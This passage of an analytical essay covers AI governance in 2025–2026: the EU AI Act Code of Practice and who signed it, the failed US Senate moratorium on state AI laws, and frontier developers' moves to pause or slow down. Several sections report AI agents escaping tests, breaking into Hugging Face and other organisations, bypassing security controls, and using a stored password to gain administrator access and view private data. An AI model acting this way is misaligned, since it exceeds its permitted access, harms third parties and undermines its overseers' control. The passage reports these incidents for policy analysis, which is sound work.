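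Companies and their critics each thought the other had too much influence. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by an association of privacy professionals, objected that model providers made up only about 4% of the participants, though the code was written for them. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that American firms were weakening the code. *Regulating AI Agents* cites their article and finds that industry did much to shape the text.

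The two complaints are compatible. Four per cent of 1,000 is only about 40, but those 40 had separate meetings with the code's drafters and could refuse to sign the code. Civil society groups could object to a draft, but the code did not need their signatures.

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024. In the second draft, they mainly clarified the text, added detail and took more account of a provider's size, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Euronews (2025) reported that by February 2025 they had asked for extra time to respond to comments and make the text legally robust. When they released the third draft in March, they told participants they still needed more consultation.

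The code was due by early May 2025. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* explains that this would have given the Commission time to approve the text or, if it rejected it, to develop another approach. The final version came about ten weeks late, three weeks before companies had to comply on 2 August. The Commission could hardly have written a replacement in that time, so it badly needed companies to accept what the chairs had produced. Companies that refused also had little time to find their own way of complying, but they knew they could not be fined for another year.

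### The replies, in order

In early July a group of companies sent the Commission a letter asking it to postpone the Act for two years. The aircraft maker Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML signed it, according to Catenaa's *Meta Won't Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025). The Commission kept to its timetable.

OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign, according to Hello Partner's *Meta refuses to sign EU AI Code of Practice in shocking statement* (2025). They took a small risk, because the Commission had not yet confirmed that following the code would count as evidence of obeying the law. On 18 July Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company would probably sign but still had to read the documents.

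Meta refused the same day. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)).

On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The next day the Commission confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance, and named the first 26 companies to sign, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025)). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the largest Chinese developers, had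 not signed by January 2026.

The rush fits the pattern of agreements bunching before a deadline, but companies could sign at any time. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission merely asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. The date mattered because the legal duties began the next day, and the Commission could not easily move those to gain a few more signatures.

### What a signature was worth

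The code has no penalties of its own, and companies that signed could withdraw at any time. The Commission promised to focus on checking whether signatories were following the code, which would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty for them. It would also be lenient at first, so a company that had not carried out every measure immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken its commitment.

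| | Signs everything | Signs one chapter, like xAI | Signs nothing, like Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By the code for that chapter, and by other means for the rest | By other means, explaining why they are enough |
| What it can expect from the AI Office | Checks that it is following the code | Those checks for one chapter, closer questioning on the others | Probably more requests for information and for access to its models |

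The Commission may also count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

Suppose that proving it has met the Act's duties costs a company 1 unit if it follows the code and 4 units if it uses its own method. Signing then saves the company 3 units. But if the code also contains measures that the Act doesn't require, and these cost 5 units, the company saves 2 units by refusing to sign. Meta's public objection amounts to a claim that it was in this second position. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same text and signed.

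In both cases the company still pays the 10. In the earlier three-developer example, a developer that stayed outside the pact avoided the whole cost of pausing and still got the benefit. A company that refuses the European code avoids only the extra measures, so a small saving in paperwork is enough to persuade most companies to sign. The Commission also didn't need every company to sign, because the law covered those that refused.

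A company that refused to sign, as Meta did, was not entirely free of the code either. The Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain how theirs met the legal duties. When the AI Office began enforcing the rules in 2026, it expected providers to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters in some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

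### xAI's single chapter

The Commission published the code as three separate chapters because every provider has duties on transparency and copyright, but the safety chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced models. A small company could therefore sign just the transparency and copyright chapters, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

xAI said that it supported AI safety but regarded the rules in the other two chapters as harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It still had legal duties on the subjects of both chapters. It rejected only the Commission's preferred way of meeting those duties, and so lost the easier way to prove compliance.

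Whether a regulator should let companies sign only some chapters depends on who would use the option. Suppose that signing each chapter saves a company 3 in paperwork. Company A thinks two chapters would each cost it 5 in measures the law doesn't require. If it must sign all three chapters or none, it refuses, because it would save 9 and pay 10. If it can choose, it signs the other chapter and gains 3. Company B objects to only one chapter, which would cost it an extra 4. If it must sign all or none, it signs the whole code and gains 5. If it can choose, it drops that chapter and gains 6. Letting companies choose therefore adds A's signature to one chapter and removes B's from one.

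There has been little sign of these losses in Europe. More than a year after the code appeared, xAI was the only company the Commission listed as having signed just one chapter. Companies that disliked parts of the code may have thought that publicly leaving out a chapter would hurt them more than signing it. Their objections may also have been weaker than their lobbying suggested. Meta could have signed a single chapter, as xAI did, but chose not to, so the option of signing in part did not win over every reluctant company.

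The Commission gained something useful for people worried about catastrophes, because xAI had produced only a draft of its safety framework by the Paris deadline and its safety practices needed outside attention. Authors and publishers did less well. The copyright chapter forbids training on pirated material and requires companies to respect owners' requests to keep their work out. Owners would have liked those promises from xAI, but now have to rely on whatever it tells the AI Office. The option of signing in part seems to have widened the code's reach more than it weakened the code, assuming that xAI would otherwise have refused altogether.

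That could change when the Commission revises the code. It plans a review at least every two years and will ask companies to sign the updated text. Each company can then choose again, knowing that xAI dropped two chapters and stayed on the list.

Meta was equally selective, but it chose between codes rather than parts of one. In August 2026 it accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). The Commission's first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations. Labelling was the promise that companies kept best in the audit of the White House commitments, and it is probably one of the easiest to keep.

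### Names that disappeared

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed in full. By 1 August, the day before the Commission could start imposing fines, it listed 21. Eight companies were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. All the large developers were still on the list.

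The Commission's list does not include reasons. The eight may have withdrawn as fines came closer, or the Commission may have removed companies that turned out not to make general-purpose models, since it had let any "potential future provider" sign. Either way, the code had achieved less than the early total suggested. A company with no model to regulate gives up very little by signing, as some of the later White House signatories had shown.

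There is little evidence that signing changed companies' conduct. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models used by German public bodies, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers on how openly the developers described them. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories disclosed more about how people could use their models (63% against 47%), but less about training data (45% against 51%) and about computing power and energy (6% against 17%).

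This comparison is somewhat unfair to the signatories. The other developers more often publish their models' weights, which reveals a good deal about a model. In addition, much of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public, so a benchmark based on public information would miss it.

### A delay for some of the rules

The companies that had asked for a delay got part of one. A package of amendments to the Act, the AI Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. According to Help Net Security, it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, until December 2027. Where such a system is part of a regulated product, the rules now start in August 2028. The package also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels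 Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Legislators did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so companies that had signed the code early still needed the preparation they had done. Companies that prepared early for the high-risk rules benefited less, because they had spent money to meet a deadline that legislators then postponed, while competitors that waited had not. When companies expect a postponement, fewer prepare in time, which makes it harder for officials to refuse one. The Commission may therefore find it harder to get early promises the next time it sets a date.

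### Questions, then perhaps an investigation

Two weeks before the fining powers began, the AI Office met the code's signatories in a taskforce that it chairs. It told them they could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, let a developer relax its safeguards if its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. A developer would now have to convince a European regulator that its clause applied, though nobody has yet tested how strict the AI Office will be.

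At the end of July OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code, as Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began. One set covered safety, including outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So companies could avoid a formal request on copyright by talking to the regulator beforehand. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included Chinese companies.

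The first serious dispute involved two companies that had signed the full code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies about these incidents.

Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Providers of the riskiest models must also reduce the risks of developing them, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. This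 duty helps the Commission's case, but a court may have to settle the question.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Because the code depends on companies' own reports, the Commission can't learn through it about incidents the companies have missed.

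The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, all civil society groups, made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders that month. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, including fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about things such as test results and computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These groups had no signature to withhold while the experts wrote the code, and were now pressing the regulator instead.

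The two companies replied on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It had not fined anyone.

Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in October, but the only publicly known incident inquiries concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code and disclosed their own failures. Their incidents may have been the most serious, and Meta may have received extra questions in private. But by December 2026 Meta had faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign.

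## The failed US Senate deal to suspend state AI laws, 2025

Developers in Europe had one AI law to obey, while in the United States every state can write its own. In 2025 the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies was to have Congress stop states from doing so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). A federal measure that keeps states from regulating the same matter is called preemption. Congress usually preempts state rules by writing federal ones, but the 2025 proposal would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without replacing them.

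### From the House to a weekend deal

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, suggested suspending state AI laws. He modelled the idea on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. House Republicans added a version to President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025, and the House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

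Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the suspension a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband would have to stop regulating AI. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted this on 21 June, according to CFO Dive, and accepted a narrower version on 27 June.

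By then the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors (Inside Privacy). The governors wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to remove the provision.

On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who had planned an amendment to strike the suspension. He cut the suspension from ten years to five and exempted laws that protect children online or a person's name, image and likeness. Country musicians in Blackburn's state wanted the likeness exemption because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. She dropped her amendment and said she was pleased with the changes (Axios (2025)).

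On Monday critics pointed out that the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could still challenge them in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that even the ELVIS Act might fail this test. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects the group's statement with others, including one from a road safety group worried about self-driving cars. The consumer group Public Citizen said the new text "fixes nothing" (Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025)). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could use his control over existing broadband grants to force states to accept the suspension. She and another Democrat, Ed Markey, prepared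 an amendment to strike the suspension.

Conservatives were pressing just as hard. On the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon's show, the activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators. Bannon and others also contacted Blackburn's office. Davis texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral despite pressure from Lutnick, Cruz and the White House AI adviser David Sacks (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)).

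Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

Blackburn explained that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Cruz had won her over with concessions to children's advocates and performers, who had no part in the deal and could reject it the next day. Once critics had persuaded her that the exemptions might not hold, she was getting little in return for her support. Her only commitment was a public statement, and breaking it probably hurt her less with conservative voters than keeping it would have.

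### Why one senator mattered so much

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians build coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra member wants a share of the gains. He expected them to build larger ones when unsure who will stay. In 1996 Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed that a larger majority can be cheaper to build if an opponent can try to win votes back.

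Suppose nine legislators don't mind whether a bill passes. A leader needs five of their votes and offers favours for them. An opponent then makes counter-offers, worth up to 12 in total, to defeat the bill. If the leader has won only five votes, the opponent needs to win back just one and can offer that legislator all 12. The leader therefore has to give each of the five legislators favours worth 12.

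| Votes the leader buys | Votes the opponent must win back | Cost per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

Buying all nine votes costs about a third as much as buying a bare majority.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and Cruz could expect every Democrat to vote against him. An amendment to strike the provision would fail on a tie, so he needed 50 votes against the amendment and could lose three Republicans. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the Republicans who rebelled included Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Blackburn would have been the fourth, so his opponents had to win back only her, and they acted last.

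This count may overstate Cruz's support. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, co-sponsored the amendment to strike the provision. If she had already decided to oppose the provision, Cruz would have lost even with Blackburn's vote unless he had won back one of the others.

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the leader wins votes with favours that leave the bill unchanged. Cruz won them by changing the text, so each concession could narrow what he was trying to pass. He still had room for another concession, because the compromise kept the suspension of laws on AI models and automated decisions (News From The States), which would have covered a successor to California's SB 1047. Dropping the burden test would have hurt developers less than losing the whole provision, and might have kept Blackburn's support. But Republican leaders wanted to pass the bill before the 4 July recess, which left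 little time to redraft.

The leaders also had to protect the larger coalition behind the tax cuts. The Washington Times (2025) describes Thune bargaining after 3.30 a.m. with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska over cuts to food aid, while Johnson and two other Republicans held out over spending. The bill passed by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and then had to return to the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for it in May but had threatened to vote against it if the AI provision stayed. The leaders had no votes to spare, so they had good reason to give up a provision that might lose them a vote.

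### What the 99 votes measured

Suppose a Republican senator values the suspension at 5, and he would lose 1 by voting for it publicly, because that would anger his governor and Bannon's audience. He should vote to keep it if he sees more than a one in five chance that his vote will be decisive. While Cruz has exactly 50 votes, every one of them is decisive, so his supporters keep backing the provision. Once Blackburn leaves, none of the others can save it alone, and each avoids the loss of 1 by leaving too.

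A bare majority of such senators therefore tends either to hold together or to collapse completely. A larger majority has a different weakness, because any single member can leave without changing the result. Groseclose and Snyder avoid this problem by assuming that legislators care about how they vote, not whether the bill passes.

The events of that night are consistent with a collapse in support for the provision. Even Cruz supported the amendment in the end, saying that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). The Senate had already held at least 45 votes in that session, and this was the first amendment to pass, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Republicans had otherwise stayed united enough to block changes. The only senator who voted to keep the provision, Thom Tillis of North Carolina,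 had announced that he would not seek re-election, so he had little to fear from angry voters.

Before the deal collapsed, about 52 senators would probably have voted to strike the provision: 47 Democrats, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn and perhaps Collins. The other 47 votes to strike it in the final tally came from Republicans. Some of them had doubts, since their governors and attorneys general had been writing to them for weeks, but many would probably have voted to keep the provision had the vote been held on Sunday. The Senate had been almost evenly split, and the suspension's supporters soon tried again.

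Trump's silence probably made it easier for Republicans to leave the deal. Cruz claimed that the president supported the five-year version, but Axios (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the provision. So Republicans who abandoned it did not have to defy him publicly. A clear endorsement on Monday would have made it harder for Blackburn and everyone after her to leave.

### From the defence bill to an executive order

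In late 2025 House Republican leaders considered putting preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had tried to do. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no power to abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's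 AI Act where they conflict.

A president can sign an order without a coalition, but an order binds states less than a statute would. By the end of November no court had endorsed the administration's theory. The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and xAI's lawsuits against it. But the state's politicians had been arguing over the act since 2024, so they might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

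The White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce it. The administration could stop a bill by influencing a few legislators, but it couldn't turn Republican voters against AI regulation.

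### Offering something in exchange

The 2025 proposal offered opponents almost nothing in return for suspending state AI laws. On 4 June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that offered more. Their Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the suspension.

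That June, the White House was also discussing a trade with Congress that would combine limits on state AI laws with support for child online safety legislation (Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026)). Blackburn had set nearly the same condition when she withdrew a year earlier, saying Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Republicans might have kept her vote by passing those first, but that would have taken far longer than the weekend Cruz had.

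In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. Those duties make up most of what California's SB 53 requires, so the bill would displace the laws that matter most to frontier developers and spare many that mattered to Blackburn's allies.

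### A floor instead of a ceiling

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal law does. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

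If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and served as a floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply. If it served as a ceiling, as the industry has sought, a national company would have a single 15-day deadline, and New York would lose its stricter rule.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, a larger majority than Cruz had, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to block a vote. Trahan's bill would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, and Trump could veto it. Any of those Republicans could ask for a ceiling in exchange for a vote. A bill with a ceiling would also have trouble, because Democrats will control which bills come to a vote.

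As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and the legislation most likely to preempt any of them would leave the stricter ones in force.

Developers are divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the 2025 suspension. In November 2026, in wider proposals for AI legislation, he wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", a passage Mowshowitz quotes approvingly. As with SB 53, Anthropic would have less to change under such a law than companies with weaker practices.

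In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including outside assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules could set either a minimum that states may exceed or a limit that they may not. OpenAI's president has helped fund a political group that campaigns for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). The donations are his own, but legislators will probably consider them when deciding how much to trust the company's request.

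Microsoft and Meta backed the 2025 suspension, and xAI has challenged a state law in court. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, still wants a consistent national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, on the same panel, objected even to a short suspension because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

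## Rival developers' moves to slow down, July to December 2026

While Congress argued over who should write the rules, two frontier developers slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training after its AI agents got out of control, and Anthropic later delayed its next model, though no incident had forced it to. Google kept releasing new models.

### Pauses after a break-in

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. On 28 July, employees of AI companies, who could not order a slowdown themselves, published an open letter on "pacing the frontier". Anthropic's Dario Amodei adopted the phrase in September.

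OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused again in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This time it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models while it worked on safety. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026).

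Anthropic had a similar problem when four of its models reached real computer systems during tests, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access and looked at a person's private data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

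Both companies lost time by pausing, but they had little choice. A developer that can't keep its agents inside a test risks lawsuits, investigations and more break-ins if it continues. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if its own systems seemed to be working and the danger was more general.

### One step alone, two with others

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed that developers improve their models more slowly. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then, AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply. He feared that agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought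 an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He set out three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
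3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two needed rivals and governments to take part.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's frankest reason for wanting them, which is that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

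Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised the same day that OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk also agreed that AI development should slow down, but his statement did not commit him to anything. President Trump pushed back, and his administration did not want to lose America's lead over China.

Amodei expected agreement with China to be difficult. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest, though he thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

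### Why OpenAI matched only the first step

Suppose that hosting evaluators gives a developer a payoff of −1 from staff time and exposure, and +2 from goodwill among recruits, customers and officials. Its net payoff is +1 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to hold off once the idea is popular.

Suppose, by contrast, that a six-week delay loses a developer 4 in sales and position, earns it 1 in goodwill, and gives both developers a safety benefit of 2. A developer that delays alone loses 1 overall, while its rival gains 2. If both delay, each gains 1, but either could gain 2 by carrying on while the other delays. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so a rival's delay is no reason to follow.

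However, part of what a developer loses by delaying is its position, and that matters less if its rival has stopped too. If delaying sets a developer back by 4 when it delays alone but by 2 when both delay, each gains a net 3 by joining the other's delay and only 2 by carrying on, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. OpenAI's pause in September may have reduced what Anthropic lost by delaying later. But Google hadn't paused, so Anthropic still risked falling behind.

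Amodei has also tried to make matching attractive. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claims that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. That may work for evaluators, who don't delay a product, but a recruit who admires a delay may still hesitate to join a company that is falling behind.

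Altman's quick reply was also only a promise. OpenAI signed its first agreements with evaluators on 16 November, nine weeks after his reply, and they gave narrower access than he had suggested.

### What rivals may agree to

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a pact to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. Good intentions are a poor defence, as an engineering society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

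An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like a pact to limit output. A developer may lawfully delay a model on its own, and a rival that sees this may independently decide to do the same. The legal risk arises when one developer tells the other that it will delay if the other does. Such conditional promises did best in the models and experiments described earlier, but they also carry the most risk under competition law. Even an invitation that the rival turns down can lead to action by the Federal Trade Commission.

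Hosting evaluators raises much less difficulty because it doesn't restrict what a company sells. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about the first of Amodei's steps, but his answer doesn't help two companies that want to bind each other to a slower pace.

Developers can ask the government to slow them all down. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and if a statute required the slowdown, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. Either route takes time, and critics can fairly suspect that the companies want rules that suit them.

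### Offers to slow down if everyone did

Anthropic had already pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In January, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had favoured a pause on the same condition. Tech Trenches called the June pledge a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

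The arithmetic supports that complaint. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 33% of the time. If Anthropic had asked for at least two of the five, its condition would be met more than 99% of the time, but it would then have had to slow down while up to three others raced, which it wanted to avoid. Its pledge was also not binding, unlike the conditional promises in the earlier three-developer example.

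Anthropic kept to this position in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would bring in evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of its plan to apply across the industry. He also found that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay a new model on its own.

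### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a very large dataset. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

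Anthropic stopped only some of its research and continued smaller experiments, which would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

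Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that he asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

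A 60-day wait would be much more restrictive than a 14-day wait. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If a company finished training a better model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest model about 29% of the time. Under a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, because the next model would be finished before they could use the current one.

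Amodei asked for other rules too. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company. The government could stop a developer from training or releasing a model that had reached a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February, and now wanted a version that bound its rivals as well.

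Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they did not offer to match Anthropic's delay. OpenAI would loosen the limits as safety methods improved, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough at each new level. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

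A limit like this needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI had recently published the perplexity of its models over time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling score means a better model. Such figures might let outsiders see whether a company had slowed down, if every company used the same text.

### What each move cost

| Date in 2026 | Move | Kind of commitment | Condition |
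|---|---|---|---|
| January and June | Offers to pause or slow down together | Talk | Every rival must do the same |
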